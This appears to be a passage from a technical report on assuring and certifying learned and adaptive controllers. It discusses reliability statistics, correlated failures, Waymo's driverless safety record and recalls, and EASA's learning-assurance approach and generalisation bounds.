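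Hand-written software isn't always repeatable either. A multithreaded program runs several sequences of instructions at once on shared memory, and small differences in timing change the order in which they read and write. Suppose a counter stands at 5 and two threads each add 1. If one finishes before the other starts, the counter reaches 7. If both read the 5 before either writes, the counter reaches only 6. Wilkinson and colleagues would still treat such a program as deterministic if its design ensures that every calculation finishes by its deadline, whatever the order. They observe that all physical systems contain some noise, which matters only if it noticeably changes the behaviour.

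Some random behaviour is harmless. For example, a controller might move the elevator at random by up to 0.1 degrees to measure how the aircraft responds. An engineer cannot predict the next movement but can check that the aircraft stays safe under any sequence of movements within that limit. Fixing the list of random numbers before the flight would make the controller repeatable but no safer.

Chaotic systems show the reverse. Take the formula

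$$x_{k+1} = 4x_k(1 - x_k)$$

with a starting value between 0 and 1. Every later value also lies between 0 and 1, and anyone can follow the calculation. But the gap between two nearby starting values roughly doubles at each step, so the sequences that begin at 0.3 and 0.300001 have nothing in common after about 20 steps. Measuring the starting value ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only about three steps.

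A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A fixed model can therefore give different outputs for identical inputs, as *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* correctly notes. If the software always took the most probable fragment, the output would be repeatable, apart from rounding effects, but the model would be no easier to predict or explain.

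### Active feedback

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* concludes that an adaptive system can be deterministic or nondeterministic, depending on where and how it uses feedback. The project had begun by treating "adaptive" and "deterministic" as opposites, and its objectives included contrasting the two kinds of system and identifying the safety issues of an "adaptive, nondeterministic" approach. Wilkinson and colleagues dropped both "deterministic" and "nondeterministic" from their analysis after reaching this conclusion. For assurance, the important issue was whether engineers could understand, predict and verify the effect of the adaptation.

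They define an adaptive system as one that changes its behaviour through active feedback to achieve a goal, despite changes in the system or its environment. The feedback consists of collecting measurements, analysing them, deciding on a response and acting. Gain scheduling doesn't count as adaptive because its decision step only looks up a stored setting, whereas an adaptive controller checks whether each adjustment improved performance and then adjusts again.

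Suppose ice makes the elevator less effective. A gain-scheduled autopilot keeps using the stored gain for its airspeed, while an adaptive one can raise the gain until the aircraft responds normally. Engineers have to design a fixed controller to tolerate such changes, which usually reduces its performance. Adaptation reduces that loss, but the controller may adapt to sensor noise, or take so long to find good settings that the aircraft is in danger in the meantime.

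The definition covers feedback that operates only during development, so it includes the training of a network that engineers later freeze. It also covers systems that adapt in service, either periodically (which the study calls partially adaptive) or continuously (fully adaptive). An assessor needs to know which of these three cases applies to a system.

### Learned and learning AI

The FAA distinguishes between learned AI and learning AI. Developers train and assure learned AI before putting it into service, and it stays static in operation. Learning AI continues to change in its operating environment. The FAA considers this difference critical because it determines whether the designer directly controls the algorithm. Other engineers, including those at EASA, call the two processes offline and online learning, but the FAA avoided these terms because readers might think they referred to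 an internet connection.

The developer can assure each version of a learned AI before release. For learning AI, the FAA writes that "it is not possible to qualify each version", so assurance has to address the learning process. The agency regards this as a research topic.

A learned controller is trained, then frozen before it enters service. A learning controller keeps changing its parameters in service. An adaptive controller is a learning controller with a fixed structure and a stated feedback rule for adjusting its parameters. A self-modifying controller can also change its structure, its code or the rule by which it learns.

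A network that is frozen after training is learned AI, whatever the training method. This includes a network trained in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which involves trial and error. Standards are covering such networks later than those trained by supervised learning. According to The Air Current, the first version of ARP6983, an aviation standard for machine learning, covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning. EASA (2026) consulted on a new issue of its guidance that adds reinforcement learning.

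### A ladder of change

The more a controller changes after engineers have examined it, the less their examination covers. The ladder below starts with the smallest change.

| Controller | What stays fixed in service | What an assessor can examine beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled gains | The formula and the whole table of gains | Every gain, and the transitions between them |
| Frozen network | The structure and all the weights | The exact network that will fly, on any chosen input |
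| Periodic retrained releases | Everything, until the next release | Each release before it enters service |
| Parameters adapted in flight | The structure, the adjustment rule and any limits | The rule, and the behaviour across the permitted range |
| Network weights learned in flight | The arrangement of neurons and the learning rule | The rule, the initial weights and any limits on the output |
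| Code or learning rule rewritten in flight | Only what the controller cannot alter | The initial program and any outside limits |

Wilkinson and colleagues left scheduled gains out of their detailed analysis because standard methods can verify a few predetermined settings. They also left out networks that developers freeze before service. In their view, these networks raise much the same safety concerns as any other fixed design, provided that someone has thoroughly reviewed their nonlinear behaviour. One extra check is to confirm that learning cannot restart by accident.

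Engineers must examine the same network that will run on the aircraft. Developers often compress a trained network to fit an aircraft computer, by removing minor connections or storing each weight with fewer bits. Because compression can alter performance, *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler et al., 2024) treats the choice of compression method as part of qualification. Any later change to the network reopens the entire qualification process.

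The need to assure each version before release limits how often a manufacturer can update a retrained network. If assurance takes six months, weekly updates are impossible. Retraining differs from learning in service because each new version is assured before use, however often the network changes. A network that engineers retrain every night is still learned AI if they assure each version before it flies, while one that adjusts itself only once a year is learning AI if nobody checks the result.

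Adapting parameters in flight removes that check, but an assessor can still analyse how the controller is allowed to adapt. In the simplified altitude-hold model with a two-second delay, the control loop is stable at any constant gain up to about 0.8 per second. Engineers might restrict the controller to gains between 0.05 and 0.4 per second and analyse that entire range. They would also have to analyse the adjustment rule, because some systems that are stable at every constant setting become unstable when the setting keeps changing.

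Testing helps much less here. Wilkinson and colleagues note that a real-valued parameter has infinitely many possible values even within a narrow range. On a computer the number is finite but still too large to test, since ten 32-bit parameters allow about 10⁹⁶ combinations. Testers may also not know what output to expect, because it depends on what the controller has learned so far.

A network that learns in flight has the same problem with thousands of parameters. Engineers can't derive a safe range for each weight because individual weights have no meaning on their own. They can instead limit the network's output, for example by allowing it to make only small corrections to a fixed controller's command. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that when adaptation sets the control parameters directly, engineers may be unable to define safe bounds or a fallback setting. The case for safety might then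 rest entirely on analysis completed before deployment.

Wilkinson and colleagues describe several ways a controller could rewrite itself: programs that inspect and alter their own structure while running, networks that add neurons in service, and genetic programming, which randomly varies a population of programs and keeps the most successful. A network that keeps growing could become too large to finish its calculations on time. The researchers excluded self-modifying code and genetic methods from their analysis because these seemed extremely difficult to model, and they thought it very unlikely that anyone would propose genetic programming for a civil aircraft.

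*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) proves that no certification procedure can examine every deterministic program with unlimited memory and running time and always finish with a correct yes-or-no verdict on the program's future behaviour. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, which is known as the halting problem. Given any program, one can construct a controller that simulates it step by step and misbehaves if and only if the simulated program stops. A perfect certifier of controllers could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Turing's result rules out.

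The theorem applies to fixed programs as well, so it is not an objection specific to self-modification. It does not cover restricted classes of program, or procedures that may return no verdict. Both exceptions can apply to flight software, because developers can limit its memory and running time, and a regulator can reject anything it cannot assess. A self-modifying controller would qualify as a restricted program only if every version it could turn into also met the restrictions.

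### The argument against design-time certification

Certification rests on specifying and verifying correct behaviour before operation, and Wilkinson and colleagues add that engineers must also be able to predict it. From this one can argue that certification at design time cannot cover a learning controller:

1. Design-time certification covers a controller only if engineers can specify its correct behaviour, predict its actual behaviour, and verify before operation that the two agree.
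2. A learning controller changes in service, so the controller that flies is not the one that engineers examined.
3. The changes depend on data from future flights, so engineers cannot predict how the controller will behave.
4. Engineers cannot verify behaviour that they cannot predict.
5. Design-time certification therefore cannot cover a learning controller.

This argument does not apply to a frozen network, because the network does not change in service. Nor does it apply to scheduled gains or, between updates, to retrained releases. Engineers don't understand a frozen network's weights, but they can predict its behaviour by computing its output for any input they choose, and the network in service will still give that output years later. They cannot try every input, but the same is true of most conventional software. A frozen network is still harder to specify than ordinary software,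 because engineers cannot trace requirements to particular weights.

A controller that adapts its parameters in flight changes in service, so engineers cannot forecast the exact command it will issue next year. They may still be able to prove that the aircraft remains stable for every parameter value the adaptation rule can produce, as long as conditions stay within stated assumptions. Aircraft designers already reason this way about turbulence. They don't know which gusts an aircraft will meet, so they show that it can withstand any gust up to a given strength.

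Testing cannot verify unpredictable behaviour, because each test needs an expected result, but such a proof can cover a whole range of behaviour at once. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly expect certification based mainly on testing to fail for adaptive systems, and recommend setting constraints on the whole system and relying more on mathematical analysis. Unpredictability therefore doesn't rule out every learning controller, but verification then depends heavily on the proof and its assumptions.

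The argument is stronger against networks that learn their weights in flight. The same reply works if engineers can prove that the learning rule keeps the aircraft stable. Otherwise, they can verify only the limits around the network, which must be tight enough to keep the aircraft safe whatever the network does.

Once a controller rewrites its own learning rule, a proof about the original rule no longer applies. Engineers could require the controller to prove each change safe before making it, but the component that checks those proofs would have to stay fixed. Without a fixed checker or fixed outside limits, the objections about change, prediction and verification all hold, and design-time certification fails.

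Regulators could also drop the requirement that all the evidence exist before operation. The FAA suggests that learning systems may need new regulations, perhaps including active monitoring or recurrent certification. Part of the case for safety would then have to come from the controller's performance in service.

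## What testing and service experience can show

If the case for a learning controller must rest partly on its performance in service, engineers need to know how much trouble-free operation can prove. That depends mostly on how rare failures have to be. A test long enough to establish a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours provides almost no evidence of a rate of one in a billion hours.

### The rule of three

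Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and each failure is independent of the others. The probability of seeing no failures in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. A tester with a clean record can then ask how large $\lambda$ could be before such a record became implausible. Taking 5 percent as the threshold gives

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

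If a controller runs for $T$ hours without failing, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/T$, a result known as the rule of three. One failure during the test raises the bound to about $4.7/T$.

Demonstrating the target of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours requires 3 billion failure-free hours. A single aircraft flying day and night would take about 342,000 years to accumulate them. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 100 years.

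The rule also assumes that the software stays the same, that somebody notices every failure, and that difficult conditions are as common in testing as in service. The last assumption is a problem for a trained network such as Pai's sign detector, because its failure rate depends on the airport.

### The case against proving ultra-high reliability by test

Two papers from 1993 made the standard argument that nobody can show such reliability statistically. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that the classical methods require exorbitant amounts of testing. It also found that reliability growth models require excessive testing. These models extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between a program's failures as developers fix its faults.

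The faults that remain after testing are the ones that rarely cause failures. Edward Adams found in a 1984 study of IBM software that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running on one machine. Fixing such a fault hardly changes the failure rate, and the repair may introduce a worse one.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem through prediction. Take an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate and then sees $T$ hours without a failure. A simple Bayesian calculation puts the chance of another $t$ failure-free hours at

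$$\frac{T}{T+t}$$

A billion hours of operation without failure gives only even odds that a system will run for another billion without failing. Littlewood and Strigini also considered models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. They concluded that combining the different kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability that engineers can justify, but not by enough.

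Software reliability can still be measured when the target is modest. The rule of three applies to demands as well as hours, so a reactor shutdown system that is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000 needs about 30,000 test demands without a failure, which a simulator can supply. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

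Standards differ on the use of statistical methods to assess software reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, though the standard also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. The committee behind DO-178C gave no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

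### Process evidence and conservative Bayesian inference

The obvious reply to the 1993 argument is that nobody certifies an aircraft on testing alone. Engineers also know how the developer wrote and checked the software. In the formula Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed for DO-178C, that evidence is relevant to $p$, the probability that the software contains no dangerous fault.

It is hard to turn evidence of a good development process into a reliability figure. The National Academies warned that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. Regulators can weigh decades of experience with airliner software against that warning, but that experience comes from one style of development, in which engineers write detailed requirements and trace them to code.

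Conservative Bayesian inference is intended to combine process evidence with test results when assessors cannot state their prior beliefs precisely. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test, then revises these probabilities using the results. Few assessors hold such detailed beliefs. In the conservative version, they state only one or two beliefs they can defend, and the rest are filled in with the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with those beliefs.

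Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) considered the case with no test results. Suppose an assessor believes that a system fails on no more than a fraction $y$ of demands, but gives a probability $x$ that this claim is false. In the worst case, the system always fails if the claim is false, so the chance of failure on the next demand is at most $x + y - xy$. An assessor who is 99.9 percent sure of a rate below 1 in 10,000 can therefore claim only that this chance is at most about 1 in 900, because the doubt, 1 in 1,000, is ten times larger than the claimed rate.

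Failure-free operation improves matters, because a system that always failed would have done so already. Suppose the assessor believes with probability $p$ that the controller has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, it fails at some unknown rate $\lambda$. After $T$ hours without a failure, the expected failure rate is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\lambda e^{-\lambda T}}{p+(1-p)e^{-\lambda T}} \;<\; \frac{0.37\,(1-p)}{p\,T}$$

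The worst value of the failure rate $\lambda$ is around $1/T$, because a much higher rate would probably have caused a failure already and a much lower one would cause few failures. The table gives the number of failure-free hours that is enough to bring the expected rate down to one in a billion.

| Prior confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 370 million |
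| 90 percent | 41 million |
| 99 percent | 3.7 million |

The fleet of 10,000 aircraft would fly 3.7 million hours in about six weeks, compared with 100 years to fly the hours required by the rule of three. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first concerns an expected rate and the second a 95 percent bound. Still, most of the time saved comes from the prior belief, and an assessor can't claim any saving without justifying the 99 percent.

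This is a serious problem for learned controllers. An assessor can reasonably think that a short, carefully checked program might contain no dangerous fault. But a network that recognises objects in camera images almost certainly gets some inputs wrong, and its developer has usually measured an error rate that confirms this. Its $p$ is therefore close to zero, and the formula doesn't help. The assessor could start instead from a belief that the failure rate is below some small value, but would need evidence for that belief, and the kind of process evidence used in DO-178C doesn't exist for trained weights.

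### Simulating rare events

Testing is slow largely because dangerous situations are rare. In a simulator, engineers can make them common and correct for it afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. If $P(x)$ is the real probability of situation $x$ and $Q(x)$ is the probability that the simulator uses, the estimated failure probability over $N$ runs is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure in } x_i]\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

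Suppose severe icing meets a strong gust on one landing in a million, and the controller might fail only on those landings. Engineers simulate 1,000 landings, include the combination in half of them, and see five failures. The combination is 500,000 times as common in the simulation as in service, so they divide the simulated failure rate by 500,000, which gives an estimate of one failure in 100 million landings. Ordinary testing would need hundreds of millions of landings to measure that rate.

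Feng and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that simulated traffic trained to behave dangerously could speed up the testing of driverless cars by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. But errors in $P(x)$, or in the simulator's model of ice or of other drivers, carry over into the estimate. Engineers know $P(x)$ least well for rare combinations of conditions. If icing and gusts coincide ten times as often as engineers assumed, failures from that combination are ten times as frequent as estimated. The estimate also omits any hazard missing from the simulator, however many runs the engineers make.

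### How updates dilute the evidence

All of these methods assume that the controller in service is the same one that accumulated the hours. Suppose the 10,000-aircraft fleet, which flies 30 million hours a year, receives a new version every two weeks. Each version then accumulates about 1.2 million hours before the next replaces it. Even if no failures occur in that time, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.6 per million hours, 2,600 times the target. Further years of service do not lower this bound, because the count restarts with each version.

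To do better, engineers must carry evidence from one version to the next. The clearest justification is a proof that the change cannot affect the safety-critical function, for example because the altered code runs in a separate partition of the computer and sends nothing to that function. Such a proof is seldom possible after retraining a network, since retraining can alter every weight. Engineers can replay recorded flights through both versions and compare the commands, but once the new version would have steered differently, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened under its control.

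Without a proof, developers can argue that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. If the evidence gives 95 percent confidence that the old version meets some bound, and 99 percent confidence that the update did no harm, then confidence in the new version is at least 94 percent. With an update every two weeks, the added doubt can reach 26 percentage points in a year, which lowers the guaranteed confidence to 69 percent. Service experience with each version would restore some of that confidence, but only for failures common enough to show up within two weeks.

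A third possibility is to test the developer's release process by treating each version as a sample of what it produces. A long run of good versions is then evidence that the next will be good too. This assumes that future changes resemble past ones in size and kind. A company that had made 50 small adjustments could not use them as evidence that a new network architecture would be good.

### Redundant versions that fail on the same inputs

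Redundancy seems to reduce the amount of testing needed. Two separately developed controllers that each fail once in 100,000 hours would together meet the airliner target, provided their failures are independent. Testing each one to that level takes 300,000 hours, which a fleet can manage.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs to the same specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on only about 1 percent of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 such cases would be expected if they failed independently. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

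The usual explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a newly written version fails on input $x$. The chance that two versions both fail on a random input is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the rate that independence predicts, and the second depends on how much difficulty varies across inputs. Suppose 1 percent of inputs each cause a tenth of all versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. A single version then fails once in 1,000 inputs. Two versions fail together once in 10,000 inputs, whereas independence would predict once in a million. Adding the second version therefore cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten instead of 1,000.

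Engineers can't measure the overlap in failures and correct for it. In a companion paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli pointed out that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the reliability levels that matter. Joint failures would be as rare as the failures the target allows, so confirming their rate would take the same billions of hours.

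Networks trained on similar data probably share more failures than hand-written programs do. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2020 that image-recognition networks with quite different designs tended to get the same images wrong, much more often than their accuracy alone would explain. In a 2025 comparison of more than 350 language models, Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Neither study involved controllers, so the size of the effect in an aircraft is unknown, but the same mechanism applies. If two teams train networks on the same flight recordings and those recordings contain no volcanic ash, neither network will have been trained for it, and both could fail in the same ash cloud.

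### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis are the largest test so far of learned software in a safety-critical role. They use trained networks to recognise what is around them and to predict what other road users will do. Developers retrain and update the software between releases, but it does not learn while in service.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated how many miles of driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are safe. American drivers then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing a rate no higher than that would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars.

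A decade later, Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has nearly reached the smaller figure. By June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It publishes its crash rates alongside estimated rates for human drivers in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
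|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent |

The first row amounts to three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance alone cannot explain the gap, even with so few crashes. Nine crashes, roughly the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval, would still be an 85 percent reduction.

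Most of the difficulty is in estimating the crash rate of human drivers. Waymo must report even trivial contact, but people do not report an estimated 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. The company therefore focuses on more serious outcomes and raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. It uses police and mileage data from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and weights the result towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

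In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read the reports on 736 crashes of automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of them to the police. Over 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer with injuries. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often.

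Waymo's estimated advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimated 1.27. Their figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and does not adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo's published San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90 percent below the first benchmark and about 47 percent below the second. Waymo's rate is lower in both comparisons, but the size of its advantage is much less certain than the 95 percent intervals suggest, because they account only for random variation in the number of crashes.

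Teoh and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Their coding was subjective, and they relied on Waymo's own mileage figures because no national rule requires companies to report them. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in their driverless crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that the company's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployment have fallen by about as much. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo drives as well as a careful person.

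Fatal crashes are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers. Waymo had none in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, but the human rate in their data would give only about 1.1 over that distance, and a fleet of average human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of none. Over 271 million miles, the same rate would give about six, and even a count of two could be luck. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it has too few miles. Instead, it offers a simulation of reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. However, crashes that people caused are a poor guide to any mistakes that only a machine would make.

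Even a perfect record over 271 million miles would not come near demonstrating the airliner target. At 25 miles per hour, that distance takes about 11 million hours, which supports an upper bound of roughly three failures per ten million hours.

### One record, many releases

Waymo's 271 million miles were driven by many versions of its software. The company pools them because dividing the miles would weaken the statistics, and it relies on a separate internal review to approve each release. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in early 2026, a version in use for two weeks would cover about 8 million. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 30 injury crashes and Waymo about five, so a large rise in Waymo's injury crashes would soon be noticeable. But human drivers would be expected to have only 1.7 serious-injury crashes, and a version no safer than a human would still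 have an 18 percent chance of having none.

A 2025 recall shows how an update can invalidate earlier experience. Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, a release dated 20 August left that feature unchanged but altered how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Cars that had stopped for a school bus began to register as blocking it, and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles in November, by which time its cars had received 12 citations.

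No collision resulted, so the episode does not appear in the crash statistics. The violations also continued. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the known violations had come after it.

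The record also covers only the conditions in which the cars gathered it. A system's operational design domain is the declared range of conditions in which it is meant to work. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets in five metropolitan areas. The same month, California barred the company from the state's freeways after its cars entered active construction zones. Waymo stopped using freeways across the country and issued a recall, but was still working on a remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents either.

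## Certifying a neural network that is fixed before service

Test hours and service experience cannot show that a trained network meets the airliner target, and DO-178C's evidence of careful coding is little help in judging the weights. EASA therefore asks how the developer chose the data, trained the network and checked the result, an approach it calls learning assurance. The approach applies to learned controllers, but EASA initially accepts it only for functions whose failure would do limited harm.

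### Learning assurance step by step

EASA worked out the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds camera-based systems for pilots. Their first project produced a 104-page report in March 2020, and their second ran from July 2020 to May 2021. EASA's definition closely follows that of development assurance. The developer does planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process, until there is adequate confidence that the network meets its requirements and copes with new or slightly altered inputs.

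Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot, is simple enough to follow through the whole certification process. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it as a compact neural network that replaces an algorithm needing much more computation. Collins took it to the FAA, whose steps are much the same as EASA's. The figures in the example below are invented.

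The developer first declares the operational design domain. For the cruise-level function, this might be aircraft weights from 50 to 80 tonnes, air up to 20 degrees warmer or colder than standard, and winds up to 150 knots. The requirements apply within that domain. For instance, at least 99.9 percent of recommended altitudes must require no more than 1 percent more fuel than the best altitude. Outside the domain, the function must give no recommendation.

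The next requirements apply to the data, which must, for example, be accurate and correctly labelled. The two most important are completeness and representativeness. Data are complete if they sufficiently cover the whole declared domain, and representative if conditions occur in them about as often as they will in service. To check completeness, the developer could divide weight, temperature and wind into ten bands each and look for examples in all 1,000 combinations. With ten variables there would be 10 billion combinations, so the developer would have to argue that some of them don't matter or can't occur.

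Completeness and representativeness can conflict in a test set. Very heavy aircraft in extreme winds may account for one flight in 10,000, so a representative set of 100,000 examples would contain only about ten of them. Adding thousands more lets the developer test the network properly in those conditions, but the average error over the enlarged set no longer estimates the average error in service. The developer has to reweight the results or keep a separate representative set.

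Data are easy to generate for the cruise-level function, because a conventional algorithm can compute the right answer for any combination of inputs. A camera-based system needs real images and people to label them. Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean told Scerri, writing for Vertical magazine, that the company was gathering data by flying aircraft and a helicopter over terrain from deserts to mountains across Europe and the US.

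The developer trains the network on one part of the data, uses a second part, the validation set, to compare versions and choose settings, and keeps a third, the test set, for the final check. EASA asks the developer to qualify the training software only if the developer claims that the training process itself reliably produces a safe network. Otherwise it prefers to concentrate on the finished network.

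Verification must show that the trained network meets its performance requirements on independent data, generalises to inputs it has not seen, and is robust to small changes in the input. EASA also expects developers to explain the network's behaviour well enough to find faults, and to add other safety measures where they can't. Recordings from service support monitoring and accident investigation.

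The developer still has to turn the verified network into a program for the aircraft's computer. If two altitudes are almost equally good, a small rounding difference could change the recommendation from 35,000 feet to 37,000. That would be harmless, but a similar change in a landing system might not be, so EASA requires evidence that the conversion has not degraded the network. If the computer is later changed, the developer must analyze which evidence still holds.

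Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left side descends from aircraft requirements to code, and the right side climbs through tests of the code, the computer and the complete system. Learning assurance adds a second V, which makes a W. In the first V, developers work down from the requirements through the data to training, then verify the trained network on the way up. In the second, they convert that network into aircraft software, then test it on its computer and in the full system. At the middle peak of the W, they know how well the network performs on the test data but not yet whether the aircraft version behaves the same way.

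### Tracing requirements to data

The declared domain partly replaces the traceability of ordinary code. An inspector can trace the fuel requirement to a region of the domain, the examples that cover it and the test results there, though not to particular weights in the cruise-level network. The developer also records how each version of the network was produced, from raw data to training run. If the network performs badly for heavy aircraft in cold air, an investigator can check whether the data were sparse, mislabelled or missing.

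The link between a requirement and a training example is weaker than the link between a requirement and a line of code. In conventional software, tracing backwards from the code can reveal a function that nobody asked for, but tracing backwards from a training example shows only why the developer included it. The network may have learned something else from that example, such as a coincidental correlation between two inputs in the training data.

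The domain also contains only the variables that engineers thought to list. A runway-detection system might have a domain defined by distance, light and weather, with thousands of images for every combination, and still fail at airports where dark repair lines cross the runway. The coverage figures would appear complete because repair lines were not a variable.

### What a test set can establish

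The EASA objective known as LM-04 asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how far a network's error rate on new inputs can differ from the rate measured on known ones. Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest such bound for a frozen network. Let $R$ be the true error rate, and $\hat{R}$ the fraction of $n$ independent test samples that the network gets wrong. If the samples come from the same mixture of conditions as service, then

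$$P\big(|\hat{R} - R| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To know the error rate to within 0.001 with 95 percent confidence, set $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and the right-hand side to 0.05:

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.001^2} \approx 1.8\ \text{million}$$

If the network gets 0.05 percent of 1.8 million samples wrong, the developer can claim a true error rate below 0.15 percent. The inequality does not depend on how the network works, so it holds for a network of any size.

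Under Hoeffding's inequality, halving the margin takes four times as many samples, and a margin of one in a billion would take about 1.8 billion billion. The inequality requires more samples than necessary when errors are rare, and a test that finds no errors needs far fewer. By the rule of three, 3,000 error-free samples are enough to claim an error rate below one in 1,000, but a claim of one in a billion still needs 3 billion. A network that makes even a few errors per million samples will not pass such a test, however long the developer continues it.

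The airliner targets are also per flight hour, while the bound is per input. A landing camera that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of 0.1 percent means about 36 wrong answers every hour. The system around the network can filter out isolated errors by comparing successive images, but a frozen network's errors are systematic, so glare that causes a wrong answer in one image will probably cause wrong answers in the next fifty as well.

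The same correlation makes the number of independent samples far smaller than the number of images. A two-minute approach at ten images a second yields 1,200 images of one runway in nearly constant light, so a developer could collect 1.8 million images from about 1,500 approaches. If each approach counts as a single sample, Hoeffding's margin grows from 0.1 to about 3.5 percentage points.

The calculation also requires the developer to fix the network before looking at the test results. Training examples don't qualify, since training adjusted the network to fit them. A bound based on training data has to hold for every network that training might have produced. If there are $N$ possible networks, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

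$$|\hat{R} - R| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat{R}$ is now the error rate on $n$ training examples. The small network with 2,901 weights and offsets, each stored in 32 bits, has $2^{92{,}832}$ possible settings. Reaching the same margin of 0.001 would take about 32 billion training examples. Mathematicians have sharper bounds than this one, but for large networks they are rarely tight enough to replace a test set.

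The formula also gives the larger sample size needed when a developer reuses a test set. A developer who trains 100 networks, tries them all on the same test samples and keeps the best one should set $N$ to 100, which raises the requirement from 1.8 million samples to about 4.1 million. That increase is manageable if the developer keeps an honest count of the attempts.

One aim of Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a two-year research project managed by EASA, was to make LM-04 achievable for applicants. The project studied methods for assessing generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness. EASA has published the project's final report, by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis.

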